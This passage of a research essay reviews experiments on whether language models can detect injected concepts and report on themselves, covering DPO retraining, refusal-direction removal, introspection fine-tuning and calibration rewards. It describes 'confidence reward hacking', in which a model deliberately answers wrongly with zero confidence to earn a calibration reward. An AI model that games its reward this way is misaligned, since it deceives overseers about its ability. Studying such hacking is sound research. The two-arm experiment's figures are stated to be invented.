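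These Olmo checkpoints lead to the chat version of the model, not the reasoning version that Heidari and colleagues studied, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning training itself.

### Retraining one part at a time

The researchers trained Olmo's SFT checkpoint once on 5,000 random pairs from Olmo's own DPO data. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. The margins of error in the table range from 1.4 to 3.6 points.

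| Training | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also compares the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO without the reference copy | +12.8 |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 |
| DPO with better and worse answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| None (the SFT checkpoint) | −11.5 |
| SFT on the better answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the better answers, with a penalty for drifting | −15.6 |
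| DPO with better and worse answers swapped | −21.8 |

The comparison between a better and a worse answer seems to cause the change. SFT on the same better answers, without the comparison, did not help. Neither the reference copy nor the SFT stage was necessary.

Training on shuffled pairs raised the score by 12 points over the starting checkpoint, to +0.6. That is nearly half of the 26 points that standard DPO gained. A model can reach zero by no longer raising false alarms, so part of the improvement may need no information about which answer was better. The ability to tell injections from ordinary trials does need that information. Even the best retrained model both noticed and named the concept in only 7% of trials.

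The subject of the training data mattered less. The pairs fall into eight domains, including code, mathematics, safety and multilingual text. Leaving out any one domain still gave scores between +8.3 and +14.2, so none was necessary. Training on one domain alone gave between +3.8 and +14.9. The paper describes every domain as sufficient in its main text but none as sufficient in its table caption. The weakest result, +3.8 for safety alone, has a margin of 2.7 and is hard to distinguish from zero. Safety data probably contains the most answers in which an assistant talks about being an AI, so exposure to such text is unlikely to explain the gain.

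However, the recipe's results depend heavily on the model and on β, the strength of DPO's pull toward the reference copy. Olmo scored +14.4 with β at 0.1 but −0.3 at 0.5. On Gemma's base model, the same method reached +4.6 at best, far below the +38.2 of Google's chat model, and scored −4.9 with β at 0.1. Google's training must include something else that matters, which the paper does not identify.

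### Does an injection just make the model say yes?

The false alarm rate comes from trials without an injection, so it cannot catch a model that says yes more often whenever researchers disturb its activations. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more inclined to answer yes to any question. They measured how much an injection raised the model's preference for "Yes" on questions about injected thoughts and on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999.

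*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers some evidence that a single "say yes" direction doesn't explain detection in Gemma. If it did, pushing the activations one way along a line could trigger detection, but pushing them the opposite way could not. Yet for 23% of the pairs of concepts that Gemma usually noticed, pushing either way triggered detection. Lindsey also found that the Claude models didn't say yes more often to unrelated questions. The Olmo results would be more convincing if the researchers had asked each retrained model such questions too.

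### Refusal and elicitation

Gemma detected many more injected concepts after researchers removed its refusal direction at every layer. They found that direction by subtracting Gemma's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. They injected concepts at half the usual strength, because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths.

| | Chat model | Refusal direction removed |
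|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Noticed and named it | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False alarms | 0% | 7.3% |

The net score rose from 10.8 to 56.5 points. Removing a random direction of the same size did not help in most settings. The effect varied widely across the five models tested. At this strength, the average gain across layers was 32.9 points for Gemma and close to zero for Olmo.

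Another experiment supports the idea that models learn to deny what they could report. The researchers trained five chat models with DPO on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed some functional counterpart to human internal states and the rejected answer denied it. All five models became better at detecting injections. Training on pairs that taught only an emotional style produced many more false alarms, and training on pairs that taught hedging had no effect.

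The ability to detect injected concepts seems to develop during post-training. In Gemma's later layers, the researchers found "gate" features that push the model toward answering no. An injected concept activates features in earlier layers that suppress these gates. When the researchers reset the strongest gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This pattern is prominent in the chat model, much weaker in the base model, and still present after the refusal direction is removed.

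General capability is a poor explanation for these results. Removing a direction from the activations raised the net score fivefold without teaching the model anything. The retraining table has no capability scores, but one pass over 5,000 pairs is unlikely to have changed capability by much. SFT on good answers should also have helped if competence were all that mattered. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model is less capable.

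Capability may still limit how far the ability can develop, since the much larger Qwen3-235B detected more injections than Gemma on the prompts where neither model had false positives. Targeted pressure remains an unlikely explanation for the ability, which looks like a by-product of learning to prefer better answers.

### Training self-knowledge directly

Researchers can also add a training ingredient that teaches self-knowledge and check whether general capability changes with it. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama models ten ordinary sentences, injected a concept into the activations for one sentence, and trained the models to give that sentence's number. The text is the same wherever the concept is injected, so a model cannot find the answer by reading more carefully. The tests used concepts that the models had not seen in training.

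| Model | Before | After | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 49.1% to 46.7% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | not given |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 69.6% to 67.7% |

Chance performance is 10%. The smallest model improved sixfold while its MMLU score fell slightly, so general capability cannot explain the gain. This is the clearest case here of training teaching a model self-knowledge.

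The models may have learned a narrow skill. Hahami and colleagues report that it carried over to a new task, in which the model had to say which of two sentences received the stronger injection. But the 1B model's average accuracy on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is about the 50% expected from guessing. The model was right every time at the best combination of layer and strength, but the researchers chose that combination after seeing the results.

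*KnowRL* uses reinforcement learning instead. The model proposes tasks that it thinks it can or can't do, then judges eight times whether it can do each one. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. After 25 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of this kind of consistency rose from 33.6% to 43.1%. Its F1 score on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. (F1 combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its flagged cases that are correct.) The paper's headline gains of 28% and 12% are relative to the starting scores.

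It is hard to say what caused these gains. The first test resembles the training reward, and the second is about whether a question has a known answer, which is the same for every model. The paper reports no general benchmark scores and no comparison run with a different reward. Its settings list a temperature of zero for the eight judgements. At that temperature a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the reward would almost always be 1 and the model would learn very little from it. The method makes sense if the setting is a misprint, but readers cannot tell from the paper whether it is.

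### When reinforcement learning weakens refusal

Ordinary RL can improve a model's capability while weakening its self-knowledge. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. After training, the models did so far less often on questions that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Zeng and colleagues also found that reasoning models declined fewer factual questions, but they compared finished models, while this study compares each model before and after one kind of training.

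The researchers then repeated the training with one change. They replaced 10% of the problems with versions that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key number, and rewarded the model for answering those with "I don't know".

| Test | 7B, standard RL | 7B, 10% unanswerable | 1.5B, standard RL | 1.5B, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 4% |
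| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% | 16% | 35% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 90% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy, 2023 AMC competition | 57% | 50% | 57% | 47% |

A small change in the data restored refusal in the 7B model but lowered its accuracy on most of the mathematics tests. The drops on AMC are uncertain because they were measured on only 40 problems. The 1.5B model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

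The model refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but a model that refused every factual question would score even higher. All five tests of answerable questions covered mathematics or related subjects, so the study cannot show whether the model also began to refuse factual questions it could answer. The reward also concerns the problem more than the model, because a problem with a missing number is unsolvable for everyone. The experiment shows that RL can suppress a behaviour people often treat as self-knowledge, and that the mix of training problems controls that behaviour.

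Confidence follows a similar pattern. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers only. The model's average confidence on AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 while its accuracy improved, leaving it too confident in its wrong answers. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests this happens because RL can only strengthen answers the model already produces, and nearly all of the starting model's answers came with high confidence. In that study, RL raised accuracy more than SFT did, but SFT gave much better calibration.

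### Changing only the reward

If rewarding correct answers leaves a model overconfident, researchers can add a reward for accurate confidence and keep the rest of the RL the same. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this. Let c be the model's stated confidence and p its true chance of being right.

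| Reward | If right | If wrong | Expected reward when c = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | p |
| Brier score only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −p(1 − p) |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | p² |

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of solving a problem. Under the Brier score alone, an honest attempt earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Under the combined reward, the honest attempt earns 0.36, so failing on purpose is no longer the better strategy. Tan and colleagues call this kind of deliberate failure confidence reward hacking.

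*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows the same thing with a different, logarithmic confidence score. On a toy task, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. With the combined reward, it kept an accuracy of 34.4% and had a calibration error of 0.02, so it would look worse than the first model if judged only by calibration.

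In one of Tan and colleagues' comparisons, on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the correctness reward gave an accuracy of 62.7% and an AUROC of 0.506, while the combined reward gave 63.2% and 0.636. Accuracy was almost equal, so better answers cannot explain the higher AUROC. But the correctness reward did not encourage the model to vary its confidence, so some of the gain may come from learning to report doubts it already had. A model can also earn the combined reward by learning which problems are hard for language models in general, rather than which are hard for it in particular.

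### A two-arm experiment

A better control would teach the same skill about a different model. The experiment below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

1. Make two copies of a checkpoint saved before RL.
2. Train both copies on the same mathematics and programming problems, with the same reward for correct answers and the same number of steps.
3. Mix in questions that ask for a prediction. In the self arm, the model estimates its own chance of solving a problem, and the reward depends on its own results. In the other arm, the model estimates the chance that Model X will solve the problem, and the reward depends on Model X's results. Model X comes from another developer and has about the same accuracy.
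4. Before and after training, ask both copies to predict their own success on new kinds of problem, and run the same general benchmarks on both.

The effect of the self-dependent reward is the difference between the two gains, which statisticians call a difference in differences:

effect = (S after − S before in the self arm) − (S after − S before in the other arm).

| | Before, both arms | After, self arm | After, other arm |
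|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting its own success (AUROC) | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Capability score | 50 | 58 | 61 |

The effect is 0.14 − 0.08 = 0.06, but it needs a correction because the self arm gained 3 fewer points of capability. If each point raises AUROC by 0.004, as in the earlier example, this difference lowered the self arm's AUROC by 3 × 0.004 = 0.012. The corrected effect is 0.06 + 0.012 = 0.072.

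The other arm gained 0.036 more than its capability explains, presumably because practice in predicting any model teaches which problems are hard and how to express doubt. Without that arm, researchers would subtract 0.032 from the self arm's gain of 0.14 for its 8 points of capability and credit the remaining 0.108 to training on itself, and a third of that figure would be wrong. Elicitation and exposure to text about AI should affect both arms about equally, so comparing the arms mostly cancels those effects too.

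A positive effect would show that the self-dependent reward caused part of the gain, but not that the models have privileged access to themselves. To test for an advantage specific to the self, researchers should also have both copies predict Model X. If the other arm gains as much at predicting Model X as the self arm gains at predicting itself, the models have simply learned about whichever system they were trained to predict.

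One remaining difference between the arms is that the model's own abilities change during RL, while Model X stays the same and is easier to learn to predict. The researchers therefore have to keep re-measuring the model's success rate. They can remove this difference by training Model X at the same time and giving it its own two arms, so that each model predicts both itself and the other, as in Binder's experiment.

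### Cost

Song, Shi and Zhao needed about 150 hours on Nvidia A100 processors for each RL run on a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chance differences between runs can be large, so each arm needs several runs. Three runs in each of two arms would take about 900 hours, and the version with two models in four arms about 1,800, plus the extra attempts needed to measure success rates. This is a small fraction of what Tice and colleagues needed for each pre-training run. A university group could afford the experiment on a small model, but only a frontier model's developers could run it on that model, for instance to find out why o3 wrote more about testing as its RL went on.

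### Do results from small models carry over?

Small models take little compute to retrain, but their results can differ from those of larger models, even in direction. The training that Hahami and colleagues used added 51 points to the score of a 1B model, 20 to a 3B model and 12 to an 8B model.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with another kind of self-report. They fine-tuned many copies of a model to have unusual habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, then trained one small set of added weights that makes each copy describe its own habit. The copies correctly described habits that were not part of this training 37.7% of the time with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% with 14 billion. Without the added weights, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

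Without that training, model size would have appeared to make no difference to this kind of self-knowledge. Testing only the smallest model would have led to an underestimate of what the training can do. Researchers should run the two-arm design on at least three sizes of one model family before extrapolating, and treat any trend as specific to the kind of self-knowledge they tested.

### Unequal gains in capability

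Two arms with equal amounts of training may still differ in capability. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* finds that existing methods for improving calibration during RL reduce accuracy, and the unanswerable problems in the hallucination study had a similar effect.

The combined reward in Tan and colleagues' comparison shows how this can happen even when a model gains nothing by cheating. Its expected value is p², where p is the chance of solving the problem. Raising that chance from 20% to 30% on a hard problem therefore raises the expected reward by only 0.05, while going from 80% to 90% on an easier one raises it by 0.17. Under the correctness reward, either improvement adds 0.10. The combined reward gives a model less incentive to improve on hard problems, so its capability may grow in different areas.

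In the two-arm experiment, researchers can avoid much of this by asking for predictions in separate episodes from the problem-solving attempts. The attempts then earn no reward for making predictions accurate, so the model gains nothing by failing on purpose. Researchers should also save checkpoints throughout both runs and compare the arms at several levels of capability as well as at the end. If the self arm is ahead at every level, the size of the correction matters much less.
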